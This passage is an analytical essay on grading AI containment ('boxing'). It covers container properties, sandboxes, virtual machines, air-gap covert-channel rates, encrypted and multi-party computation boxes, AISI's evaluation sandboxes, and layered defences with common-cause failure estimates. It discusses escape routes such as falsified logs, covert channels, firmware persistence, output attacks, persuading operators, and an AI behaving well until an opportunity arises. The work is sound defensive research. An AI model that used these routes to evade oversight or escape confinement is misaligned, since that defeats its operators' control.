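Babcock and colleagues also apply the three grades to sensitive information, which is anything that would help the AI escape, such as psychology books or the manuals for its own hardware. The light approach is to avoid giving the AI such material, perhaps by using a content filter. The medium approach lets the AI interact only with a virtual environment that contains few clues about the outside world, such as an Atari game. The heavy approach would run all of the AI's computations inside a virtual world, with a theoretical guarantee that even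 a full description of that world reveals nothing significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain such a guarantee. Hiding information also conflicts with another safety measure, teaching an AI what people value, because an AI that knows people's preferences can more easily manipulate them.

### The six properties of a container

In the 2016 paper, a container is an addition to the software on which an AI runs. It has to let researchers test an AI they don't fully understand and get results they can trust. This is difficult because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

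The paper illustrates this with an AI that has no hostile aim and wants only a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in its field. If the testing software converts scores to a wider format before showing them to the AI, the AI can get an even higher score by breaking out of the simulated console and running code on the real computer. By then it has broken out of two environments, each time for a far higher score, and it may discover the internet and all the other Mario games with low scores.

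*The AGI Containment Problem* requires six properties of a container:

- No unintended channels: developers know exactly what the AI interacts with. Besides blocking the internet, the container has to stop the AI from signalling by radio interference, reading deleted files from a disk's free space, or storing information from one test to the next.
- Trustworthy logs: a programmer who inspects the AI sees the computation it actually performed, not what it chose to show.
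- Reliable tripwires: automatic checks shut the AI down if it seems to be malfunctioning. The AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
- Reproducibility: researchers can add measuring instruments, rerun the AI on the same inputs and get the same result. Any randomness has to come from a recorded starting number.
- Secure reset: after a test, the operators can restore the hardware to a pristine state, so the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware (the software built into devices).
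- Test isolation: experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware cannot communicate with one another.

The list is based on an ideal in which the AI runs as a series of pure, deterministic function calls. The same input always gives the same output, and nothing else in the world changes. Each property rules out one way to depart from this ideal. Babcock's slides add a seventh property, that the computer runs only the code its developers want, in the places they want.

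The list does not cover persuasion. In the 2016 paper, the container enforces a policy on who may communicate with the AI and how, but the developers have to choose that policy. A container could therefore have all six properties and still allow an hour-long conversation in which the AI persuades an operator to release it.

### Memory-safe languages

The baseline protection is the programming language itself. A program that never calls a networking function should be unable to open a network connection, however clever the AI it implements. This protection often fails because much software is written in languages such as C++, where common mistakes in handling memory let an attacker take control of a program. An AI might even exploit such a mistake in its own code. If one of its components passes data to another that mishandles oversized inputs, the AI could run arbitrary code just by "thinking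 certain thoughts".

Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent most of these mistakes. They also help protect logs and tripwires, since the AI cannot overwrite memory that its program is not allowed to access. Some languages prevent race conditions (bugs in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first), which makes runs easier to reproduce. But a language cannot control radio emissions, separate two experiments that share a processor, or restore the hardware afterward.

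The protection also covers only the code written in the safe language. Torch and Theano, two popular machine-learning libraries in 2017, contained components in C, which isn't memory-safe. Writing a small new program in Rust may be a light measure, but rewriting a whole machine-learning library isn't. Even a complete rewrite would leave the hardware exposed. Researchers had already corrupted memory from within JavaScript by exploiting RowHammer, a fault in which repeated access to some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones.

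In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library for Java, another memory-safe language. A specially worded line of text could make the library fetch and run an attacker's code when it logged the line. Memory safety did not prevent this, because the library was using one of its intended features. The flaw is especially awkward for AI containers because operators keep logs to detect attacks.

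### Operating-system sandboxes

A program that uses the basic form of seccomp, a sandboxing feature of Linux, can only read, write and close files it has already opened. A more flexible form checks each of the program's requests to the kernel against a set of rules. Both are light measures that can block access to files, devices and the network. They also protect logs and tripwires if the operators keep these outside the sandbox.

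The sandboxed program still shares a kernel, processor and memory with everything else on the machine, so test isolation is weak. A program with access to a clock can infer a lot about other programs from how long its own operations take. A sandbox also does not make runs reproducible or provide a way to clean hardware that the AI has altered.

The shared kernel is the main weakness. Like Lampson's supervisor, it is outside the box, and the operators have to trust it. The 2016 paper cites a Linux flaw from 2015 as evidence that sandboxes were not yet fully secure. Two later flaws, Dirty COW (disclosed in 2016) and Dirty Pipe (disclosed in 2022), support this. Both let a program overwrite files it had permission only to read.

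Help Net Security's *Breaking out* lists both flaws among the scenarios in a benchmark for container escapes. A container is a common type of sandbox that packages a program with the files it needs but uses the host computer's kernel. Other scenarios would allow an escape even if the kernel were perfect, because they involve operator mistakes such as running a container with administrator privileges or letting it write to the host's files.

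### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own operating system and kernel, and an AI that takes over this kernel still has to defeat the software running the virtual machine before it controls the real machine. That software can restrict network traffic and keep the AI away from firmware, so secure reset is much easier. Operators can delete the virtual machine and start again from a clean copy. Test isolation also improves, though virtual machines on the same computer still share its processor. Logs kept inside the virtual machine are no safer than before.

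The 2017 guidelines classify virtualisation as light, together with firewalls and sandboxing. For the guidelines, Babcock and colleagues looked up the leading virtualisation and sandboxing products in a public database of security flaws. Every product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, and new flaws were appearing at a rate that suggested many more remained.

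In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let a program read memory it wasn't authorised to access, in some cases from inside a virtual machine. Operators could install every update to their virtualisation software and still fail to isolate a test. In March 2025, Broadcom, the owner of VMware, fixed flaws that allowed code in a virtual machine to reach the host and that it had evidence attackers were already using.

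Machine learning systems are harder to isolate because they depend on graphics processors (GPUs). According to the 2016 paper, GPUs share memory with the host computer but lack the protection mechanisms of ordinary processors. A former Nvidia developer quoted in Babcock's slides estimated that a GPU driver has one to two million lines of code, plus about another million for each programming interface it supports. An AI with access to the GPU can probe all of that code for mistakes. The guidelines suggest checking and limiting the commands that reach the GPU, but leave open how best to handle the risk.

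Large AI systems run on many computers at once, but most sandboxing tools protect a single machine. Babcock and colleagues therefore expected to need a trusted enforcer beside the untrusted AI process on each computer in a cluster. Another option is instruction-level emulation, which simulates the processor one instruction at a time. Analysts use it to study malware, but it slows programs greatly.

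None of this helps if the AI attacks through its outputs. When an operator opens an image or text file from the AI on her own computer, the file has already passed every barrier. Babcock's slides list flaws in xterm and PuTTY, two programs for displaying text. Two of the xterm flaws allowed text on the screen to run commands, so an operator who only reads the AI's answers needs secure software too.

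### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap is the most intuitive form of box, and it makes flaws in routers and firewalls irrelevant. The 2016 paper assigns it no cost grade, but the significant costs to developers that the paper mentions would make the grade at least medium. Babcock predicts in the slides that researchers will keep their computers connected so they can get work done. The likely compromise is a router that restricts where messages can come from and go to.

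Even a perfect air gap would provide only part of the first property. An AI on a disconnected computer could still falsify its logs, disable its tripwires and signal to another experiment on the same machine. It could also hide code where a reset wouldn't remove it. Babcock's slides give three examples of malware that did this, including IRATEMONK, which reprogrammed hard-disk controllers to add code to some programs as the computer read them.

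An air gap only gives operators time to test an AI, so it is no more useful than the tests. A wrong test result matters more when it decides what happens next. Suppose an air gap successfully isolates an AI for six months, but the operators then read logs that the AI has falsified, conclude that it is harmless and connect it to the internet.

Air gaps also fail in more ordinary ways. Developers may create an unintended connection while working around a technical problem. The computer may also signal by radio. Shielding against this exists, but its main users are military.

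### How much an air gap can leak

Mordechai Guri and colleagues have measured many covert channels across air gaps. They reported 1 to 8 bits an hour for heat, up to 900 bits an hour for cooling-fan noise, and up to 1,000 bits a second for power lines. Suppose an air gap leaks 1,000 bits a second, the highest of these three rates, though some other channels are faster.

At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, to transfer. A one-kilobyte message (8,000 bits) takes 8 seconds.

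| Rate | One kilobyte | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits an hour (heat) | 42 days | 114 million years |
| 900 bits an hour (fan noise) | 9 hours | 1 million years |
| 1,000 bits a second (assumed) | 8 seconds | 250 years |

A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies a terabyte, so even a fairly leaky air gap protects well against an AI sending out a copy of itself, but it protects badly against a short message. A kilobyte can hold about 170 words of instructions or 31 encryption keys of 256 bits each. To block a message of that length during a year-long test, operators would have to hold the leak below about 0.9 bits an hour, which is less than the slowest rate reported for leaks through heat. A sender and receiver who had already agreed on a single damaging fact wouldn't need a kilobyte, because Schroeder de Witt's argument about strategic leaks applies to any channel.

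These rates come from experiments in which people had prepared both ends of the channel. An AI would also need a receiver within range, so banning phones and other devices from the room is a light measure that makes all three channels harder to use. The measurements cover only the channels researchers have thought of, so their sum is not an upper bound on the total leak.

### Running the AI under encryption

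Cryptography offers a way to cover channels that nobody has listed. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed running an AI under fully homomorphic encryption, a method that lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. For any computation f and any data x, there is a procedure Eval such that

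Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x),

where Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. Here x is the AI's program with its data, and f is the rule for running a program for a fixed number of steps. The computer carries out the AI's thinking but handles only what looks like random noise, and the result is also encrypted.

The argument for safety is a proof by contradiction. If the AI could detectably affect the outside world, for example by making the processor slightly hotter, an observer could run the encrypted AI and an encrypted harmless program of the same length and tell them apart by the heat. But the encryption is secure only if no efficient method can distinguish two encrypted programs without the secret key. So if the encryption is secure, the AI has no detectable effect through heat, radio waves, timing or anything else. The same reasoning rules out software breakout, since taking over the host computer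 would be detectable. Unlike Lampson's masking rule, the proof doesn't need a complete list of channels.

The encryption is secure only if no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. The secret key must also be kept far from the AI, because a computer that uses the key may leak traces of it as radiation. Christiano was aware of this risk and suggested stronger techniques for the "exceptionally paranoid".

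The operators also have to release some output, or the box is useless. In Christiano's scheme, they ask the AI to design a new AI that is provably friendly to humans. The AI writes its answer in encrypted form, and the operators then destroy the AI. An automatic test, also running under encryption, checks the answer, and the operators decrypt a single bit that shows whether it passed. If it failed, they do nothing. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

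The method works for other questions whose answers a program can check. If exactly one answer is correct, the AI can only provide it or not, which gives it one bit of influence. If s answers would pass, the AI can choose among s + 1 outcomes, which gives it log₂(s + 1) bits, or about ten bits when s is a thousand.

A critic replied to the post that the test is much harder than Christiano supposed. The critic argued that checking whether a mind built by a hostile superintelligence is friendly would require stronger proof techniques than building a friendly AI step by step, so anyone able to do it could probably have built the friendly AI directly. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and that the boxed AI could supply the proof, but he agreed that the friendliness test is the weak point. That seems right. The encryption guarantees that only what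 passes the filter can escape, but a faulty filter can let a dangerous answer through, and nobody has a formal definition of friendliness for it to check.

Encryption also works against the purpose of a container as described in the 2016 paper. It gives the best protection against leaks but is among the worst mechanisms for studying the AI. Researchers can't watch an encrypted AI, so they can read its logs only by decrypting them, and each decrypted log is another output that the AI may have shaped. Tripwires would also have to run under encryption.

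Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is also extremely slow. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a forum post, puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, so an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take from about 3 hours to 116 days. The post says specialised hardware might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, which would still be too much for a company racing its competitors.

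Its figures are rough and inconsistent. It puts the time to multiply two encrypted numbers at nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds without encryption, which is a slowdown of a billion times or more. It also gives a formula in which the overhead doubles with each sequential step, which would exceed a factor of a million after 20 steps. All of these estimates support the conclusion that training a leading model this way is infeasible.

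*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) instead proposes secure multi-party computation, which several groups of cryptographers developed in the 1980s. This technique splits a program into shares for three or more parties, and no single share reveals anything about the program.

Suppose one number in the program is 5. Its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and gives Alice, Bob and Charlie the heights of the line 5 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 8, 11 and 14. Alice learns nothing from her 8, because lines with every possible starting value pass through that point. Any two parties could combine their points to find the line and recover the 5. (Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around, so that a share is truly random.) If the owner splits the number 2 with the line 2 + 4x, the shares are 6, 10 and 14. Each party adds its own two shares, giving 14,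 21 and 28, which lie on a line that starts at 7, the correct sum. Multiplying the shares gives points on a curve instead of a line, so the parties must exchange messages to turn the curve back into a line. With addition and multiplication, they can run any program.

This doesn't depend on any unproven mathematics, and it is much faster. The post's demonstration ran the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, about three times slower than the ordinary version. A large neural network would be much more demanding, because the parties would have to exchange messages for enormous numbers of multiplications.

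The method also replaces mathematical assumptions with assumptions about people and machines. The post's protocol requires all parties to follow the rules and have private channels to one another, and with three parties, no two may pool their shares. The post argues for safety by considering each party's computer separately, but someone who could measure the emissions of two computers might learn as much as two parties who pooled their shares. The computers would therefore have to be well separated, which brings back some of the practical problems of an air gap.

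### Sandboxes for testing AI agents

Current practice is mostly at the light end of the scale. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released free sandboxing plugins for Inspect, its software for testing what AI models can do. The tests often involve agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands. The easiest plugin to start with uses Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages containers on a larger scale. The plugin for high-risk evaluations uses Proxmox, which provides virtual machines.

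Unlike the AI in the container of 2016, the model runs outside these sandboxes. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and passes back the result. The agent therefore can't reach the evaluation's records or the model's weights through its commands unless it breaks out of the sandbox, and operators can discard the sandbox after each test. Memory-safe languages offer little protection here, because the sandbox is meant to let the agent run its own code.

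The arrangement depends on Inspect being secure. AISI recognised that agents might one day try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and it was working on defences. The arrangement also depends on test designers writing their tools correctly. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation explains that a tool call starts in Inspect's main process, and only the work that the tool hands over runs in the sandbox. If a designer mistakenly writes a tool that runs the agent's code directly, that code runs outside the sandbox.

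When AISI released the toolkit, its main concern was agents that damage infrastructure by accident, and a light measure may well be enough for that risk. AISI was also running evaluations that test whether agents can escape. In a benchmark from March 2026, it put each container inside a hardened virtual machine so that an agent that escaped the container would still be confined to the virtual machine.

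The 2016 prediction that developers would adopt measures as convenient as a software library has held up well. AISI helped several organisations adopt the sandboxes, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, abandoned its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, according to AISI's announcement of its Engineering Playbook, a later guide to building evaluation systems. Apollo said that features such as secure sandboxes would have taken it months to build.

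Costs have also continued to fall. Anyscale's *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* claims startup times of under a second and low memory use for sandboxes based on gVisor, which places an additional kernel between a program and the host's own. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they illustrate how a mechanism's cost grade can change while its strength stays the same, which is why a cost grade needs a date. Under the 2017 guidelines, for example, a mechanism that is fast but incompatible with researchers' usual tools counts as medium until someone fixes the incompatibility, and then as light.

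AISI's protocol for choosing a sandbox classifies isolation on three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can run code), host (how well the sandbox protects the computer underneath) and network (what the model can reach, including the internet). One sandbox can be stricter than another on one axis and looser on a different one, as with the boxes that traded conversation against downloads. If each axis had three settings, there would be 27 possible sandboxes, and in 162 of the 351 pairs each sandbox would be stricter than the other on at least one axis. The senior person responsible for each evaluation and its technical lead choose the sandbox case by case, according to the risk.

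## Grading by the number of independent layers

In AISI's escape benchmark, an agent that breaks out of its container still has to break out of a virtual machine. How much protection the virtual machine adds depends on how often it would fail in the cases where the container has already failed, which the cost and settings of the two mechanisms don't show. Defence in depth means stacking barriers so that a flaw in one does not by itself allow an escape. It suggests another scale, which ranks a box higher the more independent layers it has. The complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth" is mostly fair, but Turchin did put numbers on his layers, so they can be tested.

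### Turchin's four levels

Turchin took his model from nuclear power. Operators keep a reactor's chain reaction steady, and the worst danger is that it runs away. He thought the corresponding danger for an AI was runaway self-improvement. His four levels are ordered by when they would take effect during an accident.

- Safe design: the AI lets its owners switch it off and change its goals, avoids irreversible actions, and halts when something goes wrong.
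- Catching the treacherous turn (Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI starts to work against its operators): a simpler program reads a log of the AI's reasoning, which goes to a remote store that the AI cannot alter. The operators lock the AI's source code away elsewhere, and circuit breakers stop the AI if its behaviour changes suddenly.
- Isolation: the AI runs at a remote site, its program is too large to send over the available connections, and it sees only an old, static copy of the internet.
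- Remedies after escape: antivirus software looks for the AI, or a hidden switch in its code stops it when it reads a certain string of data, which people can post all over the world. As a last resort, the operators start a second copy with more resources and the single goal of stopping the first.

The nuclear counterparts include fuel that cannot explode like a bomb, emergency rods that stop the reaction, a concrete containment building and an exclusion zone. Turchin noted that the comparison is weakest at the last level. Radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI gains resources.

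He put most of his hope in the first two levels. An AI can't hide a thought before it has decided to hide its thoughts, so a monitor has a chance to catch that decision, though perhaps for only a millisecond. He thought that operators who have to rely on isolation have probably failed already, and he gave isolation roughly a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI.

The model's main attraction is that no single measure has to be good. Turchin accepted that almost all of his measures have known weaknesses. But an AI that is not yet superintelligent has to get past them with limited computing power and poor information, and improve itself without anyone noticing. Improving itself makes it harder to avoid notice. For example, an AI that builds a model of itself to experiment on would more than double its use of computing power, which its operators could see.

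Turchin also cited the safety record of nuclear power. No power plant has produced a full-scale nuclear explosion, and he estimated that the worst accidents were a million times smaller. Chernobyl, the worst of them, lacked several of the usual layers, including the containment building. However, he credited the small size of these explosions mainly to fail-safe design, since the fuel is too dilute and deforms too quickly for a large one. The record is therefore better evidence for one very strong layer than for many weak ones, and nobody has found a comparable physical limit for AI.

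### Layers in sequence

The architecture in *The AGI Containment Problem* would fit almost entirely inside Turchin's second and third levels. Its layers are parts of a computer system, and an AI can attack an outer layer only after breaching an inner one. It first has to run code of its own choosing inside its own process, then take over the virtual machine, and then break out of that into the real computer.

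Operators have time to respond when an AI has to breach the layers one after another. Babcock and his co-authors wanted intrusion detection in the outer layers, where the AI would find it harder to see or disable, so that developers could shut the AI down between breaches. If the detectors catch each breach half the time, independently of the others, an AI that has to make four breaches has a 1 in 16 chance of getting through unnoticed.

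An attack through the AI's outputs can skip these layers. The AI then needs only one breach and goes unnoticed half the time. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes such routes as reducing the system's effective depth. A grade based on depth should therefore count the layers along the escape route that has the fewest.

Even then, the count depends on how someone divides the measures, so a higher count does not necessarily mean an added layer. Turchin found four levels of defence in a nuclear plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists five, from high-quality construction to off-site emergency response. The concept originally had three, according to the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

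### Multiplying the failures

If n layers fail independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that all of them fail is

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Turchin gives the example of four layers that each fail one time in ten, so all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. For his whole system, he assumes about 30 measures that each fail nine times in ten. The probability that they all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, so together they would stop the AI about 96% of the time.

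He did not derive the 0.9 from anything, and the answer is very sensitive to it. The AI escapes 21% of the time at 0.95 and about 0.1% at 0.8.

Turchin's estimate for isolation also conflicts with multiplying the failure rates of individual measures. He lists 11 isolation measures. If each worked 10% of the time, independently of the rest, at least one would work 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69% of the time. He estimated about 10% for the whole level, the same as for a single measure. Unless the isolation measures are far weaker than the others, multiplication is wrong here, either because the measures mostly fail together or because an AI that has passed the first two levels is much harder to stop.

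Turchin's definition of independence is too weak to justify multiplying the layers' failure probabilities. He calls layers independent if the failure of one does not affect how well the others work. Multiplication requires that the others be no more or less likely to fail when one has failed. If a door has two locks, picking the first does not damage the second, so the locks meet his definition. But a burglar who has picked the first is probably good at picking locks, so the second is now more likely to fail too.

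### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several barriers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy and that the nuclear industry led the way in studying them. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators.

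Engineers often use a simple model in which a fraction β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer. If each layer fails with probability q, the shared cause occurs with probability c = βq. When it does not occur, the layers fail independently at a slightly lower rate, r = (q − c)/(1 − c). The chance that all n layers fail is then

P = c + (1 − c)rⁿ.

For Turchin's four layers, q is 0.1. If β is 5%, then c is 0.005 and r is 0.095, so P, the probability that the box fails, is about 0.0051. This is about fifty times the 0.0001 given by Turchin's multiplication.

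| Share of failures with a common cause | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 1.41% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2.65% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Doubling the number of layers from four to eight makes almost no difference once there is any shared cause of failure, because P can never fall below c. Each successive layer also performs worse against the attacks that have beaten all the layers before it. With β at 5%, the first layer fails against 10% of the attacks that reach it, the second against 14%, the third against 42% and the fourth against 87%. A test of the fourth layer alone would show a failure rate of 10%, even though it would stop only about one in eight of the attacks that got past the first three.

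The four layers are therefore worth about 2.3 independent ones, since 0.1 to the power 2.3 is about 0.005. This effective number would be a better grade than the number of layers installed.

Grading by independent layers also changes which layer to add next. Suppose a box has one layer that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second layer that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, reduces the chance that both fail to 3%. Adding one that fails only 5% of the time, but always when the first has also failed, reduces it to 5%. On similar grounds, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) recommends that researchers should often favour safety techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions as the rest.

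Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. The cheap techniques, which all rely on the same standard way of training a model, shared almost all of their weaknesses. The two most expensive techniques avoided most of those weaknesses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the techniques they studied belong to Turchin's first level. But if the same holds for boxes, a developer who stacks only cheap measures will gain less protection from each one than the number of layers suggests.

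### One attacker against every layer

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent layers of defence for AI and compares them to the use of vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. It also warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself. Unlike a virus, a hostile AI might study every layer of its confinement to find a way around it.

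Turchin reports this objection himself. Yudkowsky had argued against multiplying many small probabilities, and one reason Turchin gives is that the chance of passing each stage depends on the agent's "optimization power", so an agent with enough of it will pass every stage or find a way around them.

This can happen even if the layers share no flaw. Suppose the operators don't know how capable their AI is. There is a 90% chance that it is ordinary and defeats each layer 2% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is exceptional and defeats each layer 82% of the time. The layers fail independently against either AI, and each fails 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of the time on average, as in Turchin's example. But the chance that all four fail is about 0.1 × 0.82⁴, or 4.5%, which is 450 times his figure and means that the four layers protect only about as well as 1.3 independent layers would.

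Software defences show some evidence of this effect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier measurement of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal state. In all fifteen measurable pairs, the two defences tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. If two layers each fail 10% of the time, correlations in that range mean that both fail together 3.7% to 7.8% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. A 5% common cause corresponds to a correlation of only 0.045, so the calculation above may understate the rate of joint failure.

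When the researchers sorted the attacks by difficulty, almost all the correlations between different types of defence disappeared. The defences seem to have failed together largely because some attacks were hard for all of them to stop. The experiment used one model and single-message attacks, and its layers screened text instead of isolating a computer, so the size of the correlations may not carry over to AI boxes.

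In reply, Turchin conceded that no stack of measures would hold a superintelligence and claimed only that the layers might stop an AI of about human level from becoming one. In the example, if the operators could rule out the exceptional AI, the chance that every layer fails would fall from 4.5% to about one in six million. Reducing the probability of the exceptional AI from 10% to 1% would cut the risk tenfold, whereas adding a fifth layer would cut it by less than 20%. Turchin's reply therefore works only to the extent that operators know what their AI can do.

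It also shows that his levels are not independent even by his own definition. The second level is meant to stop the AI from improving itself. If that level fails, the third has to hold a more capable AI.

### Which failures layers are likely to share

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause. They are usually similar in function, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The same approach identifies several components of an AI box that might fail together.

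The most obvious weakness that layers can share is the people who run them. The same small staff may configure the sandbox, read the logs, answer the alarms and decide whether to release the AI, so one persuasive conversation or one misunderstanding could affect every layer. IAEA's *Implementation of defence in depth for next generation light water reactors* (1997) points out a similar weakness in nuclear plants, where human error can impair every level of defence because people work at all of them. Turchin would require a group decision for any release, delay the operators' actions and assign each operator a supervisor. These measures help less if the supervisors have the same training and hear the same argument from the AI.

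A container and the virtual machine around it run on one processor, so a flaw like Meltdown can weaken both. Adding a second copy of the same product would not help. The IAEA distinguishes two remedies: physical separation for hazards such as fire and flooding, and diversity for mistakes in design or maintenance. Where no second line of defence is possible, as with the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, it asks for extra care with materials, inspection and safety margins. The processor shared by an AI's confinement layers probably deserves similar care.

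Several layers may also depend on one response. According to *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a plant's security barriers are not independent, because they only detect or delay intruders and a response has to follow. Similarly, five alarms on an AI that all call the same engineer cannot work more than 98% of the time if the engineer misses one call in fifty.

It is less clear whether AI monitors count as independent layers. Turchin suggested running several copies of an AI on slightly different versions of a task and raising the alarm if their answers diverge. But the copies could easily make the same mistake or follow the same hostile plan, and their answers would then agree. He also suggested comparing systems that work in different ways, such as a neural network and a rule-based program, and this should work better.

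Even layers developed separately can fail together. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failure. The paper also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, a monitor from another company will add less protection with each generation of models.

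### Evidence that layers are independent

Independence would make a box much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails less than one time in ten, testers need to see it stop 29 attacks in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing four layers this way would take 116 attacks. If the layers were independent and each failed less than one time in ten, the whole box would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 attacks. The IAEA makes the same point about reactors. When a plant has several independent levels, each one needs only moderate reliability, so engineers can observe its failures and estimate how often they occur.

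The 116 tests justify the stronger claim only if the layers are independent, and testing each layer separately can't establish that. Testers have to attack all four layers together. About 600 such attacks without an escape would rule out the 0.5% failure rate in the example with a 5% common cause, but confirming a rate of 0.01% would take far more.

A quicker method is to save the attacks that beat one layer, adapt them, and try them on the next. If the fourth layer still stops nine out of ten attacks that have beaten the other three, it is probably close to independent of them. It matters that the attackers beat the earlier layers themselves, because an AI that reaches the outer layer will be strong enough to have broken the others. Testers who simply give a weak attacker control of the inner layers learn how the outer layer holds against a weak attacker.

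Testers can also list everything that two layers have in common, from processors to passwords, and remove what they can. Past failures provide further evidence. When NRC analysts assess the risk from a faulty component, they also raise the estimated chance that its counterparts in the same system have the same problem, and the NRC has found that this is often a substantial part of the risk. AI developers could adopt the same rule: when a red team breaks one layer, they would lower their confidence in every other layer built by the team that built it.

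None of this is proof, because a list of shared causes can be incomplete, just as Lampson's list of channels can. The IAEA considers common-cause effects and software reliability difficult to quantify and asks designers to limit their influence instead. The same difficulty applies to an AI box, which is mostly software. A multiplied probability rests at best on a record of tests and the judgement that nobody has overlooked a shared cause, and Turchin's 0.042 has no tests behind it. Such a figure is not a measured bound, though it may look like one.

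### Limiting the number of uses

Turchin did not expect any box to hold forever, so he proposed limiting how often people use the AI. If each use has a probability p of a fatal error, the chance of n safe uses in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of failure per use, is one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 uses all pass safely and about a 37% chance that 10,000 do. Turchin thought that problems such as ageing might need only a limited number of answers from a very capable AI, and that people could leave everything else to weaker systems.

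The figure for 1,000 uses does not depend on independence in the same way as his figure for four layers. The AI escapes the layers only if all of them fail, so a shared cause of failure makes escape more likely. Over repeated uses, a single failure is enough for the AI to escape, and the chance of at least one is at most n × p, however the failures are related. For 1,000 uses this limit is 10%, almost exactly the risk that the formula gives.

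But p has to be correct for every use. An AI that waits for a good opportunity could behave perfectly 900 times, which would be little evidence of how it will behave in the remaining 100. Operators also can't measure p by using the AI, because that would take about 30,000 safe uses and they have limited themselves to 1,000. They have to calculate it from the layers, so shared causes are again a problem. If an AI tries to escape at every use and the four layers have a 5% common cause, p is about one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. The chance of getting through 1,000 uses without an escape falls from 90% to less than 1%, and the operators would have to stop after about 20 uses to keep it at 90%.

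The total also has to include uses of every copy of the AI. Ten laboratories that each allow 1,000 uses have the same combined risk as one that allows 10,000.

It is also unclear what counts as one use. Turchin suggested counting each question to an oracle, each move by a chess program and each turn of the wheel by a self-driving car. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands in a single task, and each command is an opportunity to attack the box. If the one-in-10,000 figure applies to each command, a limit of 1,000 uses might allow only a few tasks.

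To limit uses of the AI, Turchin proposed replacing a long series of questions with one request for a narrower program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, which people could then run as often as necessary. But the answer is then a large piece of software that people will run outside the box, and it has far more room for a hidden message or a deliberate flaw than a thousand yes/no answers.

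## Grading by what the AI is able to do

Turchin claimed only that his layers might hold an AI of about human level, so their value depends on the AI inside them. Under another kind of scale, the operators therefore first estimate how dangerous the AI is, then choose a box to match. Biology laboratories work this way, with four biosafety levels whose precautions get stricter as the microbes get more dangerous. But biologists usually know which microbe they will handle before they choose a laboratory, while developers often don't know what a new AI can do until they have run it.

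*The AGI Containment Problem* ties its advice on communication to the AI's intelligence. It advises against two-way conversation above a certain level, and above a higher level it says developers should handle even the AI's log files and performance figures with great care. The paper doesn't specify either level.

### The escape-potential scale

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a four-level scale of "escape potential". The scale's examples include genetic algorithms, which develop solutions to a problem through mutation and selection, and reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from a reward.

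| Level | The AI | Example | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no potential to escape | Conventional software | Ordinary cybersecurity for the place where it runs |
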